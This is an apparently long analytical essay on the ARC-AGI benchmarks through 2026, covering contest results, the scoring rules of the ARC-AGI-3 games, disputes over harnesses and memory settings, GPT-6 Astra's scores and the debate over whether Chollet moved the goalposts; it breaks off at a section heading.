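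Chollet and colleagues also use "refinement loop" for test-time training and for the long chains of thought in which commercial models check and correct themselves. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000. By this definition, nearly every successful ARC system contains a refinement loop. The term fairly describes what the systems have in common, but it doesn't explain why some score 8% and others 54%.

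### The 2026 contest

By the time ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, The Decoder considered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated, largely because of software like Poetiq's. The ARC-AGI-2 contest continued because ARC Prize had promised to run it until someone produced an efficient solution that anyone could inspect. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, programs ran without internet access, and winners had to publish their code.

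ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal, four teams passed the 85% target on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the score came from the hidden part of the test.

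Another leading entry fit a large model into these limits. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight to run it on four L4 graphics chips, fairly modest hardware for a model of that size. Several copies of the model worked separately on each puzzle, writing and testing programs, and a further step then compared their solutions and revised the answers. The best submission scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard.

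These results cast doubt on a judgement that Chollet and colleagues published in January 2026. They wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85% on the grid puzzles, but that closing the efficiency gap still required "fundamental science and new ideas". Frieder's program had 12 hours on four L4 chips, the same allowance as in 2025, when ARC Prize valued it at about $50 for 240 puzzles. That is roughly 20 cents per puzzle, far less than ARC Prize had paid people. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design and training choices and found no single decisive component, which sounds much more like engineering than a scientific breakthrough.

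ARC Prize had chosen to publish cost per puzzle as its measure of efficiency, though Chollet could reasonably object that 20 cents leaves out the cost of training the model, and that his definition of intelligence concerns how much experience a system needs.

### Reasoning tied to knowledge

As the scores rose, Chollet's account of reasoning models changed. In 2024 he had said that o3 fixed the basic limitation of language models by recombining what they knew. By January 2026, he and his colleagues were describing a new limitation. Reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can adapt to tasks some distance from their training, but they do so reliably only under two conditions:

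- The underlying model has enough knowledge of the field.
- The task provides feedback that shows whether an answer is right.

Much of this wording first appeared in Knoop's December review of the year for ARC Prize (2025), so the thesis belongs to both of them. It differs a good deal from the memorization thesis of 2024. Chollet and colleagues called the invention of models that compose chains of thought an advance comparable to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models. They expected steady progress in automating tasks that met the two conditions, including some scientific research. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that coding agents would transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

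Programming meets both conditions. The internet is full of code, and a computer can run a program to see whether it passes its tests. Advice on whether to change careers meets the first condition at best, because the result may not be known for years and nobody learns how the alternative would have gone. According to the new thesis, companies can extend AI to more fields by collecting knowledge and building automatic checks, but they have to pay for this work in each field.

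Chollet and colleagues say that people's ability to reason, by contrast, is not bound to knowledge in the same way. This exaggerates the difference. A clever person who has never studied chemistry can't plan how to synthesize a drug, and doctors reason better about medicine than lawyers do. People probably can start with less knowledge and learn more from each example, which is what Chollet's definition of intelligence is about, but that is a difference of degree.

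The evidence for the thesis is also weaker than it first appears. Chollet and colleagues cite AI's success on ARC-AGI-2, its gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and its perfect score at that year's university programming finals. All three tasks meet both conditions, so they fit the claim that knowledge and feedback are enough, but they can't show that models fail without them. Showing that would require comparing tasks of similar difficulty that differ only in how well the training data covers them or how easily a computer can check the answers.

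Poetiq's result is better evidence on feedback. The same Gemini model, with the same stored knowledge, went from 31% to 54% when software helped it check and revise its answers. But this process also gave the model far more computation, so feedback may not account for the whole gain.

Outsiders cannot measure knowledge coverage, just as they could not measure stored templates in 2024. The thesis also allows for very impressive successes. According to Faisal, when ARC Prize announced the 2026 results, it cited the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis as problems that AI could work through once people had formalised them. Mathematics has an enormous literature and exact methods of checking a proof, so these results fit the thesis. They also make the two conditions look much less restrictive than a reader might have supposed in January, when Chollet and colleagues wrote that efficient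 adaptation leading to paradigm-shifting innovation was still "firmly within the realm of science fiction".

### Colour codes and practice puzzles

Chollet and colleagues used the same thesis to explain why scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose so quickly. They argued that models had "overfitted" on knowledge. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A reasoning model can adapt a little, so it can solve a hidden puzzle it has never seen if it was trained on enough similar ones.

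Their best evidence comes from ARC Prize's test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and referred to 6 as magenta, the same colours that ARC's display assigns to those digits. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits, and a model that had not seen ARC would be unlikely to mention colours at all.

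This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles and recognized the format, but only weak evidence about how much that helped. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, along with years of discussion and contest code, so a model trained on much of the internet would learn the colour code even if Google wasn't trying to do well on the test. Chollet and colleagues admitted that they couldn't say how large the effect was or whether the companies had intended it.

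*ARC-AGI-3* also argues that developers can, in effect, move the brute force from the test to the training. If a model practises on millions of generated puzzles, those puzzles can cover the space so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt to a new one. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote that it believed this had happened with leading models on both grid tests, "either incidentally or intentionally".

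That phrase combines the accusation that companies absorbed public puzzles into their training data, which can happen by accident, with the accusation that they generated and checked millions of puzzles, which could hardly be accidental. The colour codes support the first accusation but aren't evidence for or against the second. The companies had a motive, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025. The method was also feasible, but neither fact shows that they used it.

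Even if the companies did practise, they also have a decent answer. The launch post labels the 1,000 public training puzzles "use to train your system", and ARC Prize rewards contestants for going well beyond them. NVARC won the 2025 contest with a 4-billion-parameter model, test-time training and heavy use of synthetic data. In June 2024 Chollet had told Patel that mass-producing practice puzzles would be cheating. He needs to distinguish a contest program built to solve ARC from a commercial model whose score people take as a sign of general intelligence. Practice undermines the commercial model's score much more than the contest program's, but ARC Prize can't treat the method itself as illegitimate.

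Chen's program can't have memorized the answers, because it ran offline on puzzles that ARC Prize had never sent to any company. But practice on similar puzzles could still explain the high scores. ARC Prize had matched the public and hidden sets so that scores on the two would be comparable, which made practice on the public puzzles unusually good preparation for the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts this point and recommends that future tests make their private tasks different in kind from anything public.

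Small contest systems can score well without a commercial model's general knowledge. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard. That is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's score a year earlier, though the network is far too small to hold anything like Gemini's knowledge of the world. Its training presumably consisted largely of ARC-style puzzles. If so, specialised practice can produce much of the effect alleged in the charge.

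AlexNot, the program Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that compress the examples, guided by handwritten routines for spotting patterns. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with NVARC's system from the year before, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. So even after the redesign, a search using little compute could solve a noticeable share of ARC-AGI-2, although the 2020 program's 1.6% suggests that blind search could not.

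These systems make Chollet's charge more plausible, but they don't show that any laboratory did what he alleges. They also leave most of the gap between their scores and 91% unexplained. Because the contest requires winners to open-source their systems, researchers can test how much ARC-style practice matters by retraining a winning system without it and measuring how far the score falls. They can't do this with Gemini or GPT-5.2, whose makers keep the training data secret.

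## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to near-perfect scores in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. The best model scored 0.50% at launch. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's preferred settings but only 62.7% with ARC Prize's, which started an argument about what the test measures.

### Learning a game by playing it

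A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, makes a move and sees what changes. The game is turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Depending on the game, the player has up to five keys, an undo command and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win.

In a game called cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to realise that the picture in the top-left corner is a target, and that turning the bucket the right way before dipping it will reproduce the picture. A grid puzzle would have shown finished examples of the rule, but here the player has to gather evidence by trying actions, and guess the goal as well as the rule. *ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning how to reach it.

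Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial so easy that random moves sometimes complete it, while later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers again allowed only core knowledge, so the games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, using an idea close to the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's definition of intelligence. If a single program that could play two games was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

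ARC Prize made 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. This time it made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help much less. A company could still train a model on thousands of invented games in a similar style, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

### Human players and the squared score

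ARC Prize set the human standard by testing members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical paper reports 486. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and could try each game only once. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

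The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore has the same narrow meaning as on ARC-AGI-2. In the published results for the public games, which are the easier ones, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

The score measures action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. For a single level, the formula is:

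level score = (human baseline ÷ moves taken)²

Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 16, 20, 26 and 40 moves, and a model takes 40. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best player as the baseline, so the model would have scored (16 ÷ 40)² = 16%. In the spring, ARC Prize switched to the median player, so the same performance now scores (20 ÷ 40)² = 25%. Without the squaring, the model would get 50%, which the designers considered too generous for a player who needs twice as many moves as a person.

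ARC Prize changed the baseline because luck could limit a player's score. In at least one level, a player who made the wrong choice early could no longer get near the minimum number of moves, however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that players can make up for a poor level by beating the baseline on others. The model in the example would get this maximum if it took 16 moves. (The formula printed in the paper also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) Together the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

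Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. Suppose the model matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, scores 25% on level 2, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 100%) ÷ 15 = 30%. However few moves it uses on the first three levels, it can't get more than 6 ÷ 15 = 40%. The total score is the average over all the games. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model that uses more than five times the baseline number of moves on a level.

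*momom2's Shortform* criticised these rules, calling the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had picked the measure that gave the result they wanted. The complaint about the human figure is fair, since most attempts by real people fell short of it. But the squaring can't explain the models' low scores, which came from failing to finish levels. Because of the limit on moves, even the slowest completed level earns 4%, compared with 20% without squaring. Removing the square could therefore multiply a total by about five at most, and the best score at the launch would still have been only about 2.5%.

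### Verified scores from March to December

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model. Since September, ARC Prize has also reported results with a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features that the model's maker offers. The December figures in the table come from Faisal.

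| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | Not reported |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not reported |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
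| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's score as 30.16%, usually rounded to 30.2%, at the high reasoning setting. ARC Prize only had time to test that setting, so Opus 5 might have done better at the maximum setting. Opus 5 also finished five public games that no earlier model had beaten. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic did not explain the jump, but targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning were plausible causes.

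### How models failed in the spring

After the launch, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. Its staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning. A person then checked the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

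Most often, a model identified what a move did but never worked out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played ls20, which is about combining keys, as if it were the arcade game Breakout. In other runs, models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban and wasted moves testing rules from those games. The designers had tried to avoid any similarity with existing games, but a faint resemblance was enough to mislead the models. These mistakes are some of the best evidence for Chollet's old view that language models retrieve stored templates and apply them where they don't fit.

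The third failure was finishing a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In ar25, for instance, GPT-5.5 noticed that its moves had a mirror effect, then went back to guessing that the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 saw objects and systems where Opus 4.7 had seen pictures, but still committed to a wrong sub-goal.

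### What the harness made models forget

In March the ARC Prize Foundation had decided that official scores would use no harness. Some software still has to connect a model to the game. Its version gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and passed the model's visible reply on to the next turn.

OpenAI engineers examined the harness because they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and a few brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 frames fit within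 that limit, and a single late level can take a person 50 moves.

These conditions seem to help explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening settled questions. A model that has lost its reasons for ruling out Tetris may well consider Tetris again. Lost reasoning doesn't as easily explain why Opus 4.7 stuck with wrong theories.

The engineers then switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old parts of the conversation before it runs out of room. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the human game logs that an average tester would have scored 48%.

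OpenAI tripled a model's score by changing only what the model could remember, so the interface was holding at least one model back considerably. This undermines the technical paper's argument that neither the models' perception of the frames nor the format of the interface was limiting them. The foundation based that argument on a harness built at Duke University, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. The Duke experiment does show that a model could read the frames of at least one game.

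The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the easier public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. The article is more useful on whether ARC Prize treated the companies equally. ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead in July came from the test setup.

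Chollet replied that harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3, or containing knowledge of its format, were still off limits, but that general settings were acceptable if a company offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for the test. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this was acceptable as long as ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took his answer as a concession that Sol's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, which seems right.

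### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Independent developers had meanwhile built the kind of harness that Chollet ruled out. Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write a game's rules as a computer program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan moves. It scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

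ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar systems from the same month:

- baseline1 scored 99.0% at a cost of $400.
- Retrodict, which makes a theory account for the recorded history before spending any moves on it, scored 99.9% for $654.
- Tycho scored 100% for $2,986.

This is close to the program synthesis that Chollet has long recommended, with a language model writing the programs. Access to tools alone was not enough. When ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with memory and the ability to run code, it scored 5.2%.

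The developers reported all these scores themselves, using the 25 public games, which anyone can study while building a harness. ARC Prize had released a program that gets 100% on these games just by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. The reruns must have raised the total somewhat, but they can hardly account for the rise from the 13.3% that Sol scored on the same games with the official harness. These results suggested that models could play the games with the right support, but they were little evidence of how models would do on games the developers had never seen.

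### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra provided that evidence in September. ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness, and published the scores and the total cost of each run in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
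|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The 99.9% score was the best of six runs, and the worst was 96.7%. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a lot with the standard harness, although Astra scored twice as high there with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

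The bottom row also complicates OpenAI's explanation of why its settings help. If "none" means that Astra did no private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, yet it still raised Astra's score by more than 60 points. Better handling of the older conversation may therefore matter more than preserving private reasoning.

ARC Prize was struck by the notes Astra wrote for itself. Earlier models had also kept notes, but Astra invented a compact shorthand, a little like algebra, for each game. In s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, it planned three changes in order by writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another game, it used one short line to record the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. In the spring, models had noticed single effects but failed to connect them. Astra's notes combined objects,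 rules and unfinished plans in one description that it could use to choose its next move.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat, for predicting where the patrols would go, and for checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results separately because the human testers had no such tools.

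At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so Astra was beating typical successful players. Before the launch, the organisers expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person. They now say that expectation holds only for brute-force methods, and that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

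Each move counts as experience in Chollet's sense, so Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed. That is much stronger evidence of fluid intelligence than a high score on the grid puzzles, where nobody measured how much a solver had to see. But the move count leaves out whatever Astra learned about games in training, which OpenAI has not disclosed, as well as the years of experience people bring to the games.

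The count also excludes cost. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers $12.78 per game they tried, before bonuses. ARC Prize adds that the electricity to power a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but comparing that with the price of using Astra isn't very informative, because the price covers much more than electricity.

### Which score measures the model

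OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, and TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had left out the difference. The like-for-like score still rose eightfold in about two months.

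TNW went further and argued that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. This is less convincing, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and TNW itself notes that any developer can switch them on. No score comes from a model alone, because software always determines what the model sees on its next turn. The standard harness does this too, by keeping only what the model wrote down.

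ARC Prize had stressed that its human testers and the models received the same information and could act on it in the same ways, but only the testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter score is the better measure of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game, since the settings contain no knowledge of the games.

The standard score is still useful because ARC Prize wants to compare companies through an identical interface and can't inspect the reasoning that the adapter preserves. By December, the adapter scores were also too close to the maximum to rank models. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 2.5 points with adapters and by 20.5 points without them.

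Chollet's position changed less than the official rules did. The March paper, which credits him as the benchmark's designer, justified the ban on harnesses on the grounds that future AGI systems would not need "task-specific external handholding". That reason never applied to general memory features, but the ban covered them until OpenAI's complaint led Chollet to separate them from software built for the test. In a September post that Chollet had reviewed, ARC Prize announced that it would publish both scores from then on. It still held that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It called Astra's result a major milestone but did not call Astra AGI.

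In the same post, Momom2 had compared refusing all harnesses to refusing chains of thought on ARC-AGI-1, and had predicted that the games would become fairly easy once developers trained models to build their own harness at the start of any task. Astra's shorthand notes and the programs it wrote in PRO-LONG are similar to such a harness.

### The offline contest

ARC Prize also ran a contest on the fully private games, where programs ran offline as in the grid contest. It gave its first mid-year award, for entries up to 30 June, to Tufa Labs for "The Duck", a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python.

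Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the final contest with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Frieder reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with the same compressed Qwen model as in the grid contest, running on a single graphics card for nine hours. Several copies of the model tested hypotheses with short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. These files remained available when the model's context filled up. No part of the system was trained on the test games, so all the learning took place in the model's context and files.

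Contestants built these programs specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's. But they show that such harnesses can work on games their developers had never seen, which the self-reported results in July could not establish. This weakens the foundation's March claim, based partly on the Duke experiment, that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

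In December, ARC Prize gave first place for research papers to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who had built the Duke harness. Their method keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, which the model can search with code. The March paper had predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up in companies' own products, as chains of thought had. When OpenAI released Astra, it added an experimental feature to Codex that keeps notes from earlier parts of a long session and lets the model search the rest.

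## The charge of moving goalposts and the plan for ARC-AGI-4

By September 2026 AI had beaten all three of Chollet's tests, but ARC Prize still would not call any system AGI and was already planning a fourth test. Critics call this moving the goalposts, meaning that Chollet raises the standard whenever a model meets it.

### The case against Chollet

Chollet is partly responsible for the charge. He named his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019, but by the time of the 2024 prize it was called ARC-AGI, a name that encourages people to treat a high score as proof of AGI. That June he conceded that a score of 80% could, under fair conditions, mean that AI was on track for AGI. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, he advised people to watch its leaderboard for an AGI breakthrough. The best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months, but ARC Prize then said it was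 "not claiming that it is AGI".

On the programmers' forum Hacker News, intenex wrote that Astra had passed the most famous test of progress towards AGI, after the test's makers had made it harder several times. Intenex thought this was probably "effectively AGI" if the scores were at all accurate, and asked people who disagreed what a system would still have to do. Another commenter, refulgentis, called Chollet a curmudgeon and was sure that a fourth test would follow.

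Even admirers of the tests have trouble saying when the series should end. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto asked in July how many more versions ARC Prize could make, and whether anyone could speak of AGI while it was still possible to design one that was easy for people and impossible for AI. He answered that there is no AGI until models saturate every version, and that "even then, we may have to wait". After Astra's release, his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, noted without objecting that people keep inventing new tests.

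The way ARC Prize builds its tests also supports the critics' case. According to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of Knoop's appearance on a technology talk show, the designers of ARC-AGI-2 dropped some puzzles because people found them too hard and others because AI found them too easy. This selection means that models will do badly on almost any new test at first. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that models also scored low on ARC-AGI-3 because companies had trained them very heavily for coding, so they struggled with anything unfamiliar. If so, the first scores partly reflected what companies had chosen to work on and were a poor guide to how far away AGI was.

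### What Chollet promised, and when

ARC Prize answers that its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so they have to change as AI improves. A reader of Alberto's newsletter compared this to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which an experiment can refute a theory but never prove it. On this view, ARC-AGI can rule out human-level intelligence in a system but can't confirm it. The Hacker News commenter ACCount37 wrote that the tests were "always" about finding things that people do well and current AI does badly.

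The table sets out what Chollet and ARC Prize have said a high score would mean.

| Date | Occasion | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chollet's original paper | A human-level solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations |
| June 2024 | Interview with Patel | AI is "quite possibly" on track for AGI, if nobody trained the model for the test |
| June 2024 | ARC Prize post | "Necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI |
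| December 2024 | Post on o3 | Not an "acid test"; AGI arrives when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI |
| January 2025 | Bluesky comment | "Non-zero fluid intelligence", but little about how much |
| March 2026 | Launch of ARC-AGI-3 | Not "proof of achieving AGI", though the leaderboard is the place to watch for a breakthrough |
| September 2026 | Post on Astra | A major milestone, but no claim of AGI |

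Chollet never said that a high ARC-AGI score would prove AGI, and he and ARC Prize said well before o3 that it would not.

He did come to treat a pass as weaker evidence of fluid intelligence. In 2019 he thought a human-level solver would be able to do many things that normally take human-level fluid intelligence. By January 2025 o3 had scored about as well as an average person, and he said that passing showed only that a system had some fluid intelligence. His stated reason was that the test was very basic, which he had not stressed while models were failing it. He could also reply that o3 was far more expensive than a person and had trained on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize has made a smaller change of the same kind. Its *Leaderboard* now describes the two grid tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", which separates them from the games but also makes the earlier success sound less important.

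ACCount37's "always" isn't right either. In 2019 Chollet based the puzzles on what people know from early childhood and did not filter out the ones AI could solve. The idea of a continuing search for AI's weaknesses first appears explicitly in the December 2024 post.

The two statements from March 2026 are compatible if an "AGI breakthrough" means a big step towards AGI, but many people will have taken it to mean AGI itself. According to a post quoted by another Hacker News commenter, Chollet had written a month earlier that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test directly, as he believed they had done with ARC-AGI-2. He therefore already had another explanation for a high score, which outsiders can't check.

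Still, ARC Prize started work on each new test before models had beaten the last one. Chollet was preparing ARC-AGI-2 before OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize had previewed ARC-AGI-3 by August 2025, according to the dated list of posts on its blog, and it still called ARC-AGI-2 "undefeated" when it presented that year's contest results. According to Alberto, work on ARC-AGI-4 had begun by July 2026, when the best score he knew of on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%.

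Each version of the test has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. TBPN Digest reports that in November 2025 Knoop said the gap between human ease and AI difficulty was widening in the early ARC-AGI-3 games. He may have been right about those games, but the wide initial gap did not last.

The appeal to Popper also has a limit, because if a failure counts against a system being AGI, a pass has to count in favour of it, at least a little. Suppose someone gives a new system a 10% chance of being AGI and is certain that AGI would pass the test. If a system short of AGI has a 20% chance of passing, a pass raises the probability that the new system is AGI to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%. If a system short of AGI has a 90% chance of passing, a pass raises it only to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90),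 or about 11%. Someone who believes that models passed the first two tests without being AGI should expect the same to happen on a third, and should be less impressed when it does. But in that case the leaderboard was never a good place to look for AGI, and Chollet should have said so when he directed people to it.

### Which of Chollet's claims survived

Chollet made at least three skeptical claims, and they have fared very differently. Much of the argument about goalposts comes from treating them as one.

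Chollet's absolute claim in October 2024 that ordinary language models can't adapt to anything new was wrong. Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o had already contradicted it, and Chollet maintained it after o3 only by no longer counting o3 as an ordinary language model. The charge that he moved the goalposts is fair here, because he had widened his exceptions to include models that simply write out a chain of thought. The milder claim that models adapt poorly without reasoning fits the evidence much better, including GPT-4.5's low scores.

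Chollet's claim that scaling alone won't lead to AGI has hardly changed. Around the launch of the prize, Knoop said in Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." ARC Prize still held in December 2025 that AGI would take new ideas. In 2024 Chollet was mainly thinking of larger models trained on more text, and he was right that these would not be enough to solve his puzzles. But OpenAI said that o3 beat o1 because of more reinforcement learning, which is also a kind of scaling. ACCount37 argued that a bigger model with more test-time compute usually beats the tests, and that no new ideas are necessary.

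Whether that is right depends on what counts as a new idea. Frieder's contest system combined pruning, compression, cooperating agents and some reinforcement learning, all fairly familiar techniques. If each counts as a new idea, nobody could refute the claim. Nobody has yet built AGI in Chollet's sense, so what it would take is still unknown.

Chollet and ARC Prize's most consistent claim has been that no current system is AGI. This is probably still true by their definition, which covers every skill a person can learn. Astra has shown human-level learning efficiency in only one kind of small game.

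The evidence for the claim has weakened, though. In December 2024, Chollet could point to easy puzzles that o3 failed. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize said that there is no AGI as long as a gap remains between AI and human learning, and scores below 1% made the gap obvious. Once Astra had beaten typical players with OpenAI's settings, ARC Prize had to rely on the limits of the test, pointing out that the games have a narrow format, predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike the real world. That is a good reason not to declare AGI, but it isn't evidence that Astra would fail at any particular task.

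### How people read the Astra result

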